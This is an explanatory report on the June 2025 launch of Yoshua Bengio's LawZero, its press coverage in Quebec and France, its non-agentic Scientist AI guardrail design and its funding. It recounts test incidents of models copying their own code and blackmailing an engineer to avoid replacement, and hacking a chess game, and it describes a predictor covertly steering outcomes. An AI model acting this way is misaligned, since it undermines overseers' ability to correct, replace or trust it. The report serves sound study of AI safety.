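# Quebec and French press coverage of the launch of Yoshua Bengio's LawZero (LoiZéro), June 2025

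## What did Yoshua Bengio launch in Montreal on 3 June 2025?

LawZero (LoiZéro in French) is a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal that works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio announced it on 3 June 2025, and Le Devoir, La Presse and Radio-Canada in Quebec and Le Monde in France reported the launch. The organisation wants to make AI that is "safe by design", meaning that safety should come from how the system works rather than from corrections engineers add after training. Its central project is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. LawZero (2025) said in its launch statement that its technical team had more than 15 researchers. Donors had put up about $30 million, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025).

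### The founder

Bengio is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which underlies today's AI systems. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). He also founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

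He turned to the dangers of AI late in that career. LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, the biography on the organisation's website, dates the change to 2023. Having seen how fast private companies were moving toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks), he decided to spend the rest of his working life preventing catastrophes. In a more personal account for Time, he wrote that once he grasped what a crash would do to the people he loved, he felt he had "no other choice".

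On 28 March 2025 Mila (2025) announced that Bengio was giving up the post of scientific director to become its founder and scientific advisor. Mila said he wanted more time for AI safety research and international governance, and did not mention a new organisation. Hemmadi (2025), in *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director*, reported in September that Bengio had stepped down in March to launch LawZero. Launch coverage was less reliable on the date, and The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* described him as still planning to leave the post. He remained a research member of Mila and continued to supervise students. Mila had incubated LawZero and became its operating partner, so LawZero looks more like a spin-off from Mila than a break with it.

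### The reasons he gave

Bengio's case begins with three recent incidents involving AI models, which he described in *Introducing LawZero*, his blog post for the launch. One model learned that a new version was about to replace it and secretly copied its own code into the system where the new version would run. Claude 4, a model from the US company Anthropic, chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. Another model, facing certain defeat at chess, hacked the computer to win.

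All three incidents happened in experiments. Bengio described the code-copying case as an experiment, The Decoder specified that the blackmail came in a test scenario, and the chess game was also a researchers' test. The incidents are therefore evidence of what a model can do in a situation someone has set up, but little evidence of how often it would do the same in ordinary use. Bengio's phrase "early warning signs" fits that kind of evidence. He went further when he wrote that the results "point to an implicit drive for self-preservation", because that attributes a drive to the models rather than only describing their behaviour. A model trained on human writing might act the same way by imitating people, who also resist being got rid of.

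This may not matter much for his argument. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the February paper that sets out the research plan, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat imitation of humans as one of two main routes to dangerous behaviour. The other is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to maximise a reward. They argue that an AI with superhuman abilities and only ordinary human self-preservation instincts would already be a serious danger. On its home page, LawZero also blames misaligned behaviour by AI systems for "serious real-world incidents".

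The case for LawZero also concerns who builds AI and under what pressure. In the blog post, Bengio compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with no signs or guardrails and his children and grandchild in the car. He wrote that there may be a great prize at the top, and that competition between companies and countries pushes the drivers to speed up. LawZero is a nonprofit in response to that pressure. According to the launch statement, this structure insulates it from both markets and governments, either of which might compromise safety.

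Bengio also wrote that AI research, "especially my own research", had long taken human intelligence as its model, including the capacity to act on goals. He now doubted that it was wise to copy people, with their biases and their ability to deceive, into machines that might surpass them. He proposed instead an AI trained somewhat like a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

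### What Scientist AI is for

By then, the leading AI companies were concentrating on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as browsing or writing code, with little supervision. Scientist AI would be non-agentic, meaning it would only answer questions and estimate probabilities. LawZero said at the launch that the system could oversee AI agents, speed up scientific discovery, and advance the understanding of AI risks and how to avoid them.

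The February paper has nearly the same list, but its last item is more ambitious. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to research how to build superintelligent AI more safely, and whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible at all. They worry that an untrustworthy agent asked to help design its successor might introduce flaws that researchers could not detect. Bengio's blog post also mentions designing safe AI agents as an eventual aim. The project therefore aims to develop a trustworthy predictor before any powerful agent, rather than to oppose agents as such.

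### How the system would work

In the February paper, Bengio and twelve co-authors name three ingredients of an agent: intelligence, the ability to affect the world (which they call "affordances"), and goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Bengio and his colleagues claim that loss of control requires all three ingredients, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. They propose to keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

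The system has two components, a "world model" that proposes explanations of the evidence and an "inference machine" that uses those explanations to answer questions.

1. The system takes in observations, including things people have written. It treats a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it and leaves open whether it is true. A lie is then just one more fact to explain.
2. The world model generates several competing explanations, each a set of causes and effects that could have produced the evidence.
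3. Each explanation receives a weight, which depends on how well it fits the evidence and how simple it is. Every extra bit of information that an explanation needs halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024.
4. Given a question, the inference machine works out what each explanation implies, averages the results according to the weights, and reports a probability.

In symbols, the last two steps are

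weight of a theory ∝ P(evidence | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

P(answer | question) = sum over all theories of [weight × P(answer | question, theory)]

with the weights scaled to add up to 1. This is standard Bayesian statistics. The difficulty is that nobody can list all possible theories, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the average. Much of its training material would come from the world model itself, which can simulate as many cases as the available computing power allows. They compare this to the game of Go. The rules fit on a page of code, playing well takes a large network, and the program AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games that it had generated from the rules.

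Averaging is meant to counter the overconfidence that ordinary training tends to produce. Suppose two explanations fit the evidence equally well, but only one implies that an action is dangerous. Nothing in ordinary training makes a network keep both, so it can settle on the harmless one, in effect by accident, and rate the action as safe. An average over both would include the risk in the answer.

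Other parts of the design are meant to keep the system from developing goals. It would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer. Its training would reward accuracy on a fixed body of data, not the effects of its answers on the world. Users could also ask about an imaginary world in which nobody reads the answer, which removes any chance of a self-fulfilling prophecy about an election, for example. None of this stops a person from deliberately turning the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and want another copy of the system to screen questions and answers, along with laws and security measures.

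LawZero has since restated the design for general readers in *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues. The paper still breaks agency into three ingredients, and describes the system as a generator and a neutral estimator that checks it.

### The guardrail

Of the three uses, oversight of AI agents is the closest to practice. It relies on a guardrail, a system that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the estimated risk of harm is too high. In the February paper, Scientist AI first works out the plausible readings of a safety rule, since a rule such as "do no harm" can mean several things. It then estimates the probability that the proposed action would break the rule on at least one of those readings, and the guardrail rejects the action if that probability is above a set limit.

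In an invented example, an AI agent that looks after a company's computers proposes to delete a folder of old files. The guardrail has two explanations of what the folder is, and its limit for the risk of serious harm is 1%.

| Explanation | Probability that it is right | Chance of harm if it is right | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the files are spare copies | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
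| B: the files are the only copies of records still in use | 0.1 | 20% | 2% |
| Averaged risk | | | about 2.1% |

The guardrail blocks the deletion because the averaged risk, 2.1%, is over the 1% limit. A system that used only explanation A, which is very probably correct, would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the deletion. Nearly all of the risk comes from explanation B, which is probably wrong. If someone checked the folder and the probability of B fell below about 4.5%, the averaged risk would drop below 1% and the deletion could proceed.

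The paper also has a stricter rule, under which the guardrail rejects an action if harm is plausible on any reasonable reading of the safety goals, whatever the average. With a limit of 5% in the example, the deletion would pass on the average, but the stricter rule could still stop it if a one-in-ten explanation counts as plausible. Earlier theoretical work is similarly cautious. Its abstract appears on Mila's profile page for Pietro Greiner, a co-author of the February paper, and its method is to find the most worrying hypothesis that is still plausible and use it to set an upper bound on the risk. Such caution presumably leads to more refusals of harmless actions.

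Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that Bengio insisted the guardrail be "at least as smart" as the agent, since a cleverer agent could find a way around it. This requirement made the project ambitious, because an organisation with 15 researchers was proposing to match the understanding, if not the ability to act, of the largest AI companies' best systems. LawZero planned to begin with open-source models and scale up through partnerships with governments or other research institutions. The paper similarly proposes adapting an existing language model as a guardrail in the short term. The full Scientist AI would come later and be trained from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up human-like goals.

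In June 2025, LawZero consisted of a team and a research plan. The launch statement called Scientist AI a "practical, effective and more secure alternative" to current agents, but according to the February paper, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small, specialised problems. LawZero published a formal safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, in July 2026.

### The name in English and French

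The name "LawZero" comes from science fiction. Decades after giving his fictional robots Three Laws, Isaac Asimov added a Zeroth Law that overrides them. Under it, a robot may not harm humanity or, as quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, "by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". The law fits Bengio's project only loosely, because it binds a machine that acts and Scientist AI is supposed not to act at all. But many of Asimov's plots depend on disputes over what a word in a law means, such as "human", and the guardrail is meant to handle a similar problem by weighing several readings of a safety rule.

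LoiZéro is the literal French translation of LawZero and dates from the launch. Bengio used it on his French blog in June 2025, when he announced an organisation "nommée LoiZéro". LawZero's Bluesky account uses both names side by side and describes the organisation in French as an OBNL, the Quebec abbreviation for a nonprofit. The system's French name is less settled. LawZero's French research page, *Recherche*, uses both "IA-Chercheuse" and "IA-Chercheur", the feminine and masculine forms of "researcher AI", although the ideal behind the system is still a "scientifique idéalisé". The French term for a guardrail is "garde-fou", the everyday word for a railing that keeps people from falling.

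## How did Le Devoir, La Presse, Radio-Canada and Le Monde report the launch?

Of the four outlets, only Le Monde is confirmed to have reported the launch. No full article from any of them was available, so the information here comes from Ground News, a website that groups press reports of the same event. *"Safe-by-design" AI* (2025), from Ground News, has one line in English for each of three French-language reports, one from Paris and two from Montreal. Ground News credits Le Monde with breaking the news in Paris on Tuesday 3 June, so the Paris line is almost certainly Le Monde's. Ground News does not name the Montreal outlets, which could be two of Le Devoir, La Presse and Radio-Canada, but Montreal has other French-language newsrooms. The headlines, the bylines and the names of anyone quoted besides Bengio are missing for all three reports.

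The lines seem to be the outlets' own words, roughly translated. Ground News also has a line for a German report that closely matches the standfirst (the sentence under the headline) of heise online's *AI pioneer Bengio founds organization for AI safety*. Both describe Bengio as a Turing Award winner who wants to put security above commercial interests. If the French lines were made the same way, they show how each newsroom chose to introduce LoiZéro, but they are a poor guide to the rest of the article. The heise online standfirst, for example, is about commerce, while the article opens with Bengio's warning that we are playing Russian roulette with the future of our loved ones.

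### Le Monde

Le Monde reports that the "computerist" Yoshua Bengio is announcing the creation of LoiZéro, a laboratory to develop "safe" artificial intelligences able, among other things, to prevent "catbot risks". "Computerist" is a literal rendering of *informaticien*, a computer scientist. "Catbot" is probably a machine translation of "chatbot", since *chat* is French for cat.

If so, Le Monde introduced the project through the kind of AI its readers knew best. That is a reasonable choice for a general newspaper, but a reader with chatbots in mind might expect a project about wrong or offensive answers. LawZero's guardrail is meant for AI agents, which can take actions as well as converse.

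Le Monde's quotation marks around "safe" are harder to interpret. On the morning of the launch, LawZero (2025) posted announcements on Bluesky, using "safe-by-design AI" in the English post and "systèmes d'IA sécuritaires" in the French one. *Sécuritaire* is the everyday word for "safe" in Quebec, but in France it more often relates to law and order, and a Paris editor would normally write *sûr*. The translation does not show whether Le Monde was quoting an unfamiliar Quebec usage, attributing the claim to Bengio, or keeping some distance from it.

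LawZero's own French wording was also weaker than its English phrase "safe by design", which is a claim about why the system would be safe. The French launch post describes an organisation "visant à concevoir des systèmes d'IA sécuritaires" (aiming to design safe AI systems), which any AI company could say. By February 2026 LawZero was using a closer equivalent, "sécuritaire dès la conception". French-speaking journalists who relied on the launch post would not have had that phrase, and so would have missed the main thing that sets the project apart.

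### The two Montreal reports

According to the first Montreal line, Professor Bengio launched LoiZéro to create "an ethical and safe model to train artificial intelligence". The word "ethical" fits the project badly because it suggests a machine with good values, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to have no preferences of its own. The reference to training also fits badly, since training other AI systems was not among the three uses that LawZero listed at the launch. This second mismatch may come from the translation, as a phrase meaning "a model for training AI" in the sense of a better method would fit Bengio's plan quite well.

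In the second Montreal line, "the Montreal specialist" describes LoiZéro as "a guard" for "that the AI behaves well". The odd grammar comes from the French *pour que l'IA se comporte bien*, and "guard" is probably a translation of *garde-fou*, LawZero's word for a guardrail. This description is the more accurate of the two, although it covers only one of the three uses.

The wording also closely resembles a quotation in a story by Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency. In AFP's Spanish version, Bengio says that an early goal is a form of AI that can serve as a safeguard to ensure that AI behaves well. The Montreal outlet may therefore have run AFP's copy, perhaps with a local edit, since AFP called Bengio a "Canadian professor" rather than a Montreal specialist. But AFP took the quotation from a video on LawZero's website, where any reporter could have found it. Because the Montreal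 story has no byline, the shared wording shows only that the two stories had a common source.

AFP's story and Le Monde's line resemble each other more faintly. AFP's Spanish text opens with an organisation that aims, above all, to design software capable of preventing abuses by AI agents. Le Monde's line follows the same sequence of a new organisation, its purpose and a capacity to prevent harm. French newspapers, including Le Monde, often publish agency copy, with or without additions. Le Monde, however, seems to have written of chatbots rather than agents.

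### What the news agencies sent out

The agency stories matter because many newsrooms would have had them on the day of the launch, whether or not they printed them. AFP's story exists in at least two versions, Spanish and English, which differ in more than language (AFP, 2025). The Canadian Press, Canada's national news agency, supplies Quebec media through its French-language service, La Presse canadienne. The agency's English story is *Yoshua Bengio launches new AI non-profit focused on safer systems* (2025).

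| | AFP, English | AFP, Spanish | The Canadian Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dateline | New York | New York | Montreal |
| Opening | A pioneer is building software to watch a technology that is taking over human tasks | A Canadian professor presents an organisation that will work to prevent abuses by AI agents | A Canadian AI pioneer is launching a nonprofit for safer AI |
| Dangers named | Disinformation, bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, deception | Malicious use, self-preservation, deception | Self-preservation, deception |
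| Anthropic's blackmail test | Yes, at the end | Yes, in the middle | No |
| "Scientist AI" by name | Yes | No | No |
| Donor named | Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt Sciences | None |
| Mila | No | Yes | No |

Bengio is the only person quoted or paraphrased in any of the three. The Spanish version attributes his words to the launch statement and the website video, and neither AFP version mentions an interview.

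The Canadian Press added almost nothing to LawZero's statement. It described the organisation as "committed to advancing research and developing technical solutions for safe-by-design AI systems", which is word for word from the statement's first sentence. It then listed the three planned uses and gave Bengio's reasons in indirect speech. It said the project involved "non-agentic AI" but did not explain the term.

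AFP gave more background, explaining what an AI agent is. Its English version described the commercial goal behind agents as "virtual employees" who could do almost any human job at a fraction of the cost. AFP also discussed LawZero alongside products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that companies were already using throughout the digital economy. Both the Spanish and English versions included an important qualification that a short news story could easily have omitted, which is that the blackmail incident happened in a test. The Spanish version described it as a simulation, and the English version said it happened during safety testing.

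The agencies also made the project sound more ordinary than it was. AFP's Spanish version describes LawZero as working on an AI "with limited autonomy" for scientific research, but Bengio proposed a different kind of system, one with no goals at all. The English version calls LawZero a "company", though it is a nonprofit. The error is small, but awkward in a story that quotes Bengio's complaint that AI "is developed to maximise profit".

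The coverage did not mention algorithmic bias. In his launch post, Bengio had named it as one of three known dangers that LawZero's research should make less likely, along with intentional misuse and loss of human control. AFP covered the other two, while The Canadian Press covered only the behaviour of the models themselves. Of the three dangers, bias was the one that had already affected people in ordinary life, for instance through automated decisions about jobs and loans. Leaving it out made the project look more exclusively concerned with future catastrophe than Bengio had presented it.

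### Who was first

Ground News credited Le Monde with breaking the story, but only among the seven articles it had grouped together. The American magazine Time reported the launch in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025), timestamped 04:01 UTC on 3 June, which was 00:01 in Montreal and 06:01 in Paris. LawZero published its first Bluesky post, in English, at 10:10 UTC and the French one six minutes later.

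Time published the story about six hours before LawZero announced the launch on Bluesky. A publication time of one minute past midnight usually means an embargo, under which journalists get the material early and agree not to publish before a set time. If there was one here, Le Monde may have been under it too, in which case neither outlet had a scoop.

### A Montreal story or an international one?

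One Montreal outlet identified Bengio by his city and the other by his title of professor, while Le Monde identified him by his profession. This is what one would expect of local and foreign coverage, but the three surviving sentences are too few to establish a pattern. Where a story was written also did not reliably predict its local content. The Canadian Press story has a Montreal dateline but contains nothing else about the city, while AFP's Spanish story, written from New York, explains that LawZero started under the auspices of Mila.

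The French trade magazine ActuIA also covered the launch. Its article *LawZero* opened with the new organisation and its safe-by-design approach, then turned to the troubling experiments described in Bengio's blog post.

Later coverage is easier to identify, but it concerns Bengio's wider views more than the launch. In September 2025 he appeared on the podcast of Rad, Radio-Canada's journalism lab, in an episode about the risk of losing control of AI. He wrote afterwards that they had discussed the race between developers and ways to make AI safer. In October he posted about his public discussion in Montreal with the economist Daron Acemoglu on the social, political and economic effects of AI, and linked to a Le Devoir article. In January 2026 La Presse included his thoughts on AI risk in a series whose title asked whether the technology was beneficial or catastrophic ("salutaire ou catastrophique").

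The French magazine L'Express interviewed Bengio in October 2025 and gave the interview a European angle. It wrote in the headline that he almost hoped the AI bubble would burst, and in the standfirst that he urged Europe to wake up. In his own summary, Bengio mentioned his optimism about technical solutions first, then Europe's need to stay competitive and independent in AI.

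## Who paid for LoiZéro, and was the money enough?

Philanthropic donors paid for LoiZéro's launch with about US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. That was enough to hire a team and test the idea, but not to build a guardrail as capable as the leading companies' AI agents, and Bengio made clear at the launch that he would need more. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, roughly seven times the launch sum. If they pay it all, the two governments will be by far the largest backers of an organisation that chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure.

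### The launch donors

In its launch statement, LawZero named five donors that had supported the project during its incubation at Mila:

- The Future of Life Institute is a US nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. In 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their most powerful work for six months. Bengio was the lead signatory, as Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, recalled.
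- Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute.
- Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, is a US grantmaker with a long-standing programme on AI risk. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.
- Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation associated with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.
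- The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is a Californian charity that manages other people's giving, often through accounts whose holders recommend where the money should go.

The foundation listed last may have been passing on money from a donor whom LawZero did not identify. LawZero also introduced the list with "including", so there may have been other funders. It did not say how much each funder gave, so an outsider could not tell whether the project depended on one large gift or several smaller ones.

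### US$30 million or $40 million?

The launch statement gave no funding total. Press reports put it at $30 million, and McIntyre (2025) specified US dollars in *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents*. LawZero confirmed the figure in August 2025, when it compared its funds with the US$30 million it had at the launch.

Some Canadian accounts give a larger number. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* put the launch money at $40 million from philanthropic backers. This is almost certainly the same US$30 million expressed in Canadian dollars. Bloomberg's *Canada Funds Quantum Firms to Keep Them From Flocking to US* (2025) equated C$92 million with US$66.8 million. At that rate, US$30 million is about C$41 million, while LawZero's later total of US$35 million is about C$48 million, too much to round to 40.

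Bengio told the news site Axios at the launch that the money should cover the basic research for about 18 months, until roughly December 2026. That is US$20 million a year, or about US$1.3 million per researcher for a technical team of just over 15. A nonprofit would normally pay far less than that in salaries, so he was presumably allowing for new staff, computing or both.

### Did the French-language reports ask about the money?

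None of the three French-language summaries on Ground News mentions a donor or a sum. The full articles may have covered both, so the summaries do not show whether Le Devoir, La Presse, Radio-Canada or Le Monde asked if the budget was sufficient or if the donors compromised LoiZéro's independence. The news agencies named at most one donor, so their reports would not have prompted the question about independence. LawZero's statement named all five donors but not the amount, for which a reporter would have needed another source.

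The question about independence was fair. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt also invested in it. People behind three of the five named donors had therefore put money into a company whose agents Scientist AI might one day have to check. Bengio had also cited Anthropic's blackmail test as a reason for founding LawZero. It is hard to say whether LawZero's work would help or hurt those investments. A working guardrail would make agents easier to sell, but Bengio's warnings could make customers and regulators more cautious. Donors also get no ownership of LawZero.

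The donors' earlier concern with AI risk is less troubling. Bengio changed the direction of his research in 2023, two years before the launch, so the donors more likely chose him for his views than shaped them. Their preferences could still affect the laboratory's future work. Because it depends on donors worried about catastrophe, it has a financial reason to prioritize catastrophic risks, and its work on algorithmic bias could suffer.

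LawZero's answer was to be a nonprofit. It has no shareholders who expect a return, though it does have to keep its donors willing to give. In January 2026 it added a board of directors and a global advisory council, which LawZero said would oversee its operations and keep it to its mission. Bengio sits on the board, as does Valérie Pisano, the chief executive of Mila, so it is not wholly external.

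### What US$30 million could buy

Bengio told The Guardian that a first demonstration of the method should persuade donors, governments or AI labs to provide more money. He did not claim that the launch money would pay for the finished system. Starting with a demonstration is sensible for an untested idea, because funders can see a result before risking hundreds of millions of dollars. But success with a small model would not show whether the method works with one large enough to match the leading agents, so the next funders would have to take that partly on trust. Money from AI labs would also bring back the commercial interests that LawZero had set out to avoid.

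LawZero told The Globe and Mail in February 2026 that "the vast majority" of its spending was for compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Hiring more slowly would therefore save relatively little.

The technology writer Dana Blankenhorn (2025) wrote in *Bengio and LawZero* that Bengio had raised $30 million but "needs 10 times that amount", or US$300 million. This was one commentator's judgement rather than a budget, but it was not far off what LawZero later obtained. The Canadian and German offer is worth about US$218 million at Bloomberg's rate, and philanthropy had by then brought in at least US$35 million.

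### The Gates Foundation grant

LawZero announced its first new funding, a grant from the Gates Foundation, on 25 August 2025. LawZero (2025) said the grant would help it develop Scientist AI, along with benchmarks (standard tests) and algorithms for AI safety. It also said the system could be useful in scientific research and drug discovery.

LawZero did not disclose how much the Gates Foundation gave, but it said it had raised more than US$35 million, up from US$30 million in June, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. If the foundation was the only new donor, it gave about US$5 million, which would cover three months of spending at the launch rate.

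The Gates Foundation's grant mattered more for the mix of donors than for the budget. The foundation is best known for its work on health and poverty, so LawZero now had a major backer whose main concern was not AI risk. But the money still came from another technology fortune, which Bill Gates made at Microsoft.

### Canada and Germany

The government funding took at least seven months to arrange. On 14 February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Five days later Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer". Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that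 LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total. The Globe and Mail wrote that the talks concerned more than $100 million.

The announcement came on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. LawZero (2026) described the funding as a commitment of "up to CAD $300 million". Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Yoon (2026).

The table gives all the announced funding in Canadian dollars, using Bloomberg's rate for the US sums. The German figure is the C$300 million minus Canada's share.

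| Announced | Funder | Sum | In Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Launch donors | about US$30 million | about C$41 million |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation and any other new donors | about US$5 million or more | about C$7 million or more |
| September 2026 | Canada | C$150 million | C$150 million |
| September 2026 | Germany | €100 million | about C$150 million |

Not every report kept the important words "up to". Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, wrote that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million. Part of the uncertainty may be the exchange rate. The two shares add up to C$300 million only if a euro is worth C$1.50, and each cent of difference changes the total by C$1 million. Governments also often pay large grants in stages, as the recipient spends money or reaches agreed milestones. It is unclear whether that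 applies here, or how much of the money has reached LawZero.

In Quebec, Fortin (2026) covered this announcement in French in *ALL IN 2026*, a short article for the technology site MinuteTech. He reported that LoiZéro would receive "jusqu'à 300 millions de dollars", keeping the qualification "up to". He explained what the money was for, but gave no timetable or conditions and did not ask whether it would be enough.

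LawZero plans to enlarge its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Each government can therefore cite planned activity in its own country.

The February documents show that the two governments were preparing to support LawZero well before the events that made the announcement look like a response. A week before the announcement, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of several AI companies then called for slower development. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Canada's AI Safety Institute received $50 million in the national AI strategy. The Canadian share of LawZero's funding is three times that amount, which suggests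 that the support was more than symbolic.

### Is C$300 million enough?

Whether the money was enough depends on how fast LawZero grows. It had about 40 staff in July 2026, and Sam Ramadori, its co-president and executive director, told Patriquin that he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 in the years after.

LawZero's launch budget was US$20 million a year, or about C$27 million. Divided among the around 30 employees it had in early 2026, that gives a rough estimate of C$0.9 million a year per employee, including computing. At that rate, C$300 million would last an organisation of 100 people a little over three years, and one of 300 people about 13 months. The true cost per person could well be higher, because larger models need more computing.

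Whether the money is enough also depends on what LawZero builds. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing AI models, which is far cheaper than training a large model from scratch. Catherine Saine, the vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that LawZero would "maybe at the end" have a completely new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude. The companies behind those products spend billions of dollars a year, so C$300 million could plausibly pay for the guardrail but probably not for a competing model.

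### A new question about independence

If Canada and Germany pay in full, they will have supplied about 86% of the money in the table, leaving LawZero less insulated from governments than it set out to be. It has some protection because it doesn't depend on a single backer for all its money. But the governments have their own aims. In a statement that Riehl quoted, Solomon said the investment would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". LawZero says it believes AI should be a global public good. These aims are compatible while the work is research in Montreal and Berlin, but they could conflict if LawZero wanted to share a valuable system with countries that Ottawa regards as rivals.

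A conflict of interest could also arise in Canada. Saine hopes to build LawZero's methods into the products of companies such as Cohere, a Toronto AI developer. Ottawa has committed about $240 million to Cohere, according to The Globe and Mail, so it would be funding both a guardrail and a company whose models the guardrail might flag as unsafe. There is no sign that the government has tried to influence LawZero's research.

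Patriquin reported that LawZero was also developing products to sell, although it had not decided what they would be. Sales could make it less dependent on governments, but they would also give it customers to please. Ramadori played down the commercial side, saying that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles in this place".

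## Could the approach work, and what has been shown since?

LawZero's main result since the launch is a mathematical argument, published in July 2026, that training would be very unlikely to produce a Scientist AI that works against its users. The argument depends on untested conditions and doesn't settle whether the system could catch a clever AI agent.

The three French-language summaries on Ground News describe what LoiZéro would do but contain no doubts about whether it could, so this report has none to attribute to Le Devoir, La Presse, Radio-Canada or Le Monde. The doubts below come from English-language coverage, Bengio's interviews, and objections that LawZero's researchers raised to their own work.

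### Capability without goals

Bengio's early claims about whether the approach could work were modest. *AI Pioneer Develops ’Watchdog’ System to Curb Rogue Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying it is "theoretically possible to imagine machines that have no self" and no goal of their own. But he wanted the guardrail to be at least as smart as the agents it checks. An agent can run experiments, look up missing facts and adapt, so a system that only answers questions might fall behind.

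Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reply in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the predictor does not have to gather information itself. Ordinary code around it, which they call a scaffold, can run searches and database lookups, and the predictor then treats the results as further evidence. People can audit that code far more easily than they can find a hidden goal in a neural network.

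They also argue that Scientist AI could do whatever a language model does. Developers train language models to predict the next word, and a user could ask Scientist AI for the probability of each possible next word. The argument is about what the design allows, and they have not verified that current training methods can achieve this. They also assume as much data and computing power as an ordinary model needs, so matching a leading company's model could take close to that company's computing power.

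One advantage a guardrail has over an agent is that it can refuse when it is unsure. But if it blocked every plan it could not understand, the agent would be useless for the hardest work.

### Does approving actions make it an agent?

A guardrail's estimates determine which actions go ahead, so they affect the world. Bengio and his co-authors accept that an AI agent with a Scientist AI guardrail is still an agent as a whole, but they claim that the predictor inside can remain "disinterested", with no stake in the effects of its answers.

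Accuracy alone would not ensure this, as a simplified version of an example in the paper shows. A counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor publishes the chance of a step to the right, and that forecast sets the actual odds, so any forecast between 25% and 75% is accurate. A predictor with a hidden preference for +10 could forecast 75% whenever the counter was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above. It would steer the counter to +10 without making an inaccurate forecast.

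The proposed defence is to reward accuracy in training and never the effects of an answer. In the mathematical version, training must treat two futures alike if they share the same past and nothing in the predictor's starting assumptions distinguishes them. Left and right are mirror images in the example, so a predictor with the same symmetry would have to match any pull toward +10 with an equal pull toward −10, and the steering strategy would fail. However, the paper notes that the symmetry would not stop a predictor from holding the counter at zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The paper also concedes that outsiders could hardly verify the property by watching a system's behaviour.

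The training rule forbids some of the adjustments that software companies routinely make after releasing a product. For example, a company could not keep whichever version of the guardrail drew the fewest complaints about blocked actions, because it would be selecting the guardrail for the effects of its answers. LawZero could still record what happened after release and use it as evidence when training a later version.

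### Adoption in a commercial race

Fortune (2025) reported that Bengio considers Silicon Valley's AI race dangerous, which raises the question of why the companies in it would slow down for his guardrail. They might do so partly because they could keep their agents, since LawZero wants its model to work in tandem with them, according to Bloomberg. But they would still have to pay for the checks. Running a second model as capable as the agent on every action could nearly double the computing bill, and wrongly blocked actions would cause delays.

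Bengio does not expect goodwill to solve the problem. Goldman (2026) recalled in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio had said at Davos a year earlier that companies were putting their resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck". He told her that many leaders at the major AI companies share his concerns, but that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He attributed this to "motivated cognition", in which people avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image, and said he had experienced the same thing in his own AI research.

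That may explain the companies' behaviour, but it gives them no reason to change it. Companies might voluntarily adopt a cheap guardrail that prevented expensive accidents. They would probably adopt a slow or costly one only if a law or a very large customer required it.

### How real are the dangers?

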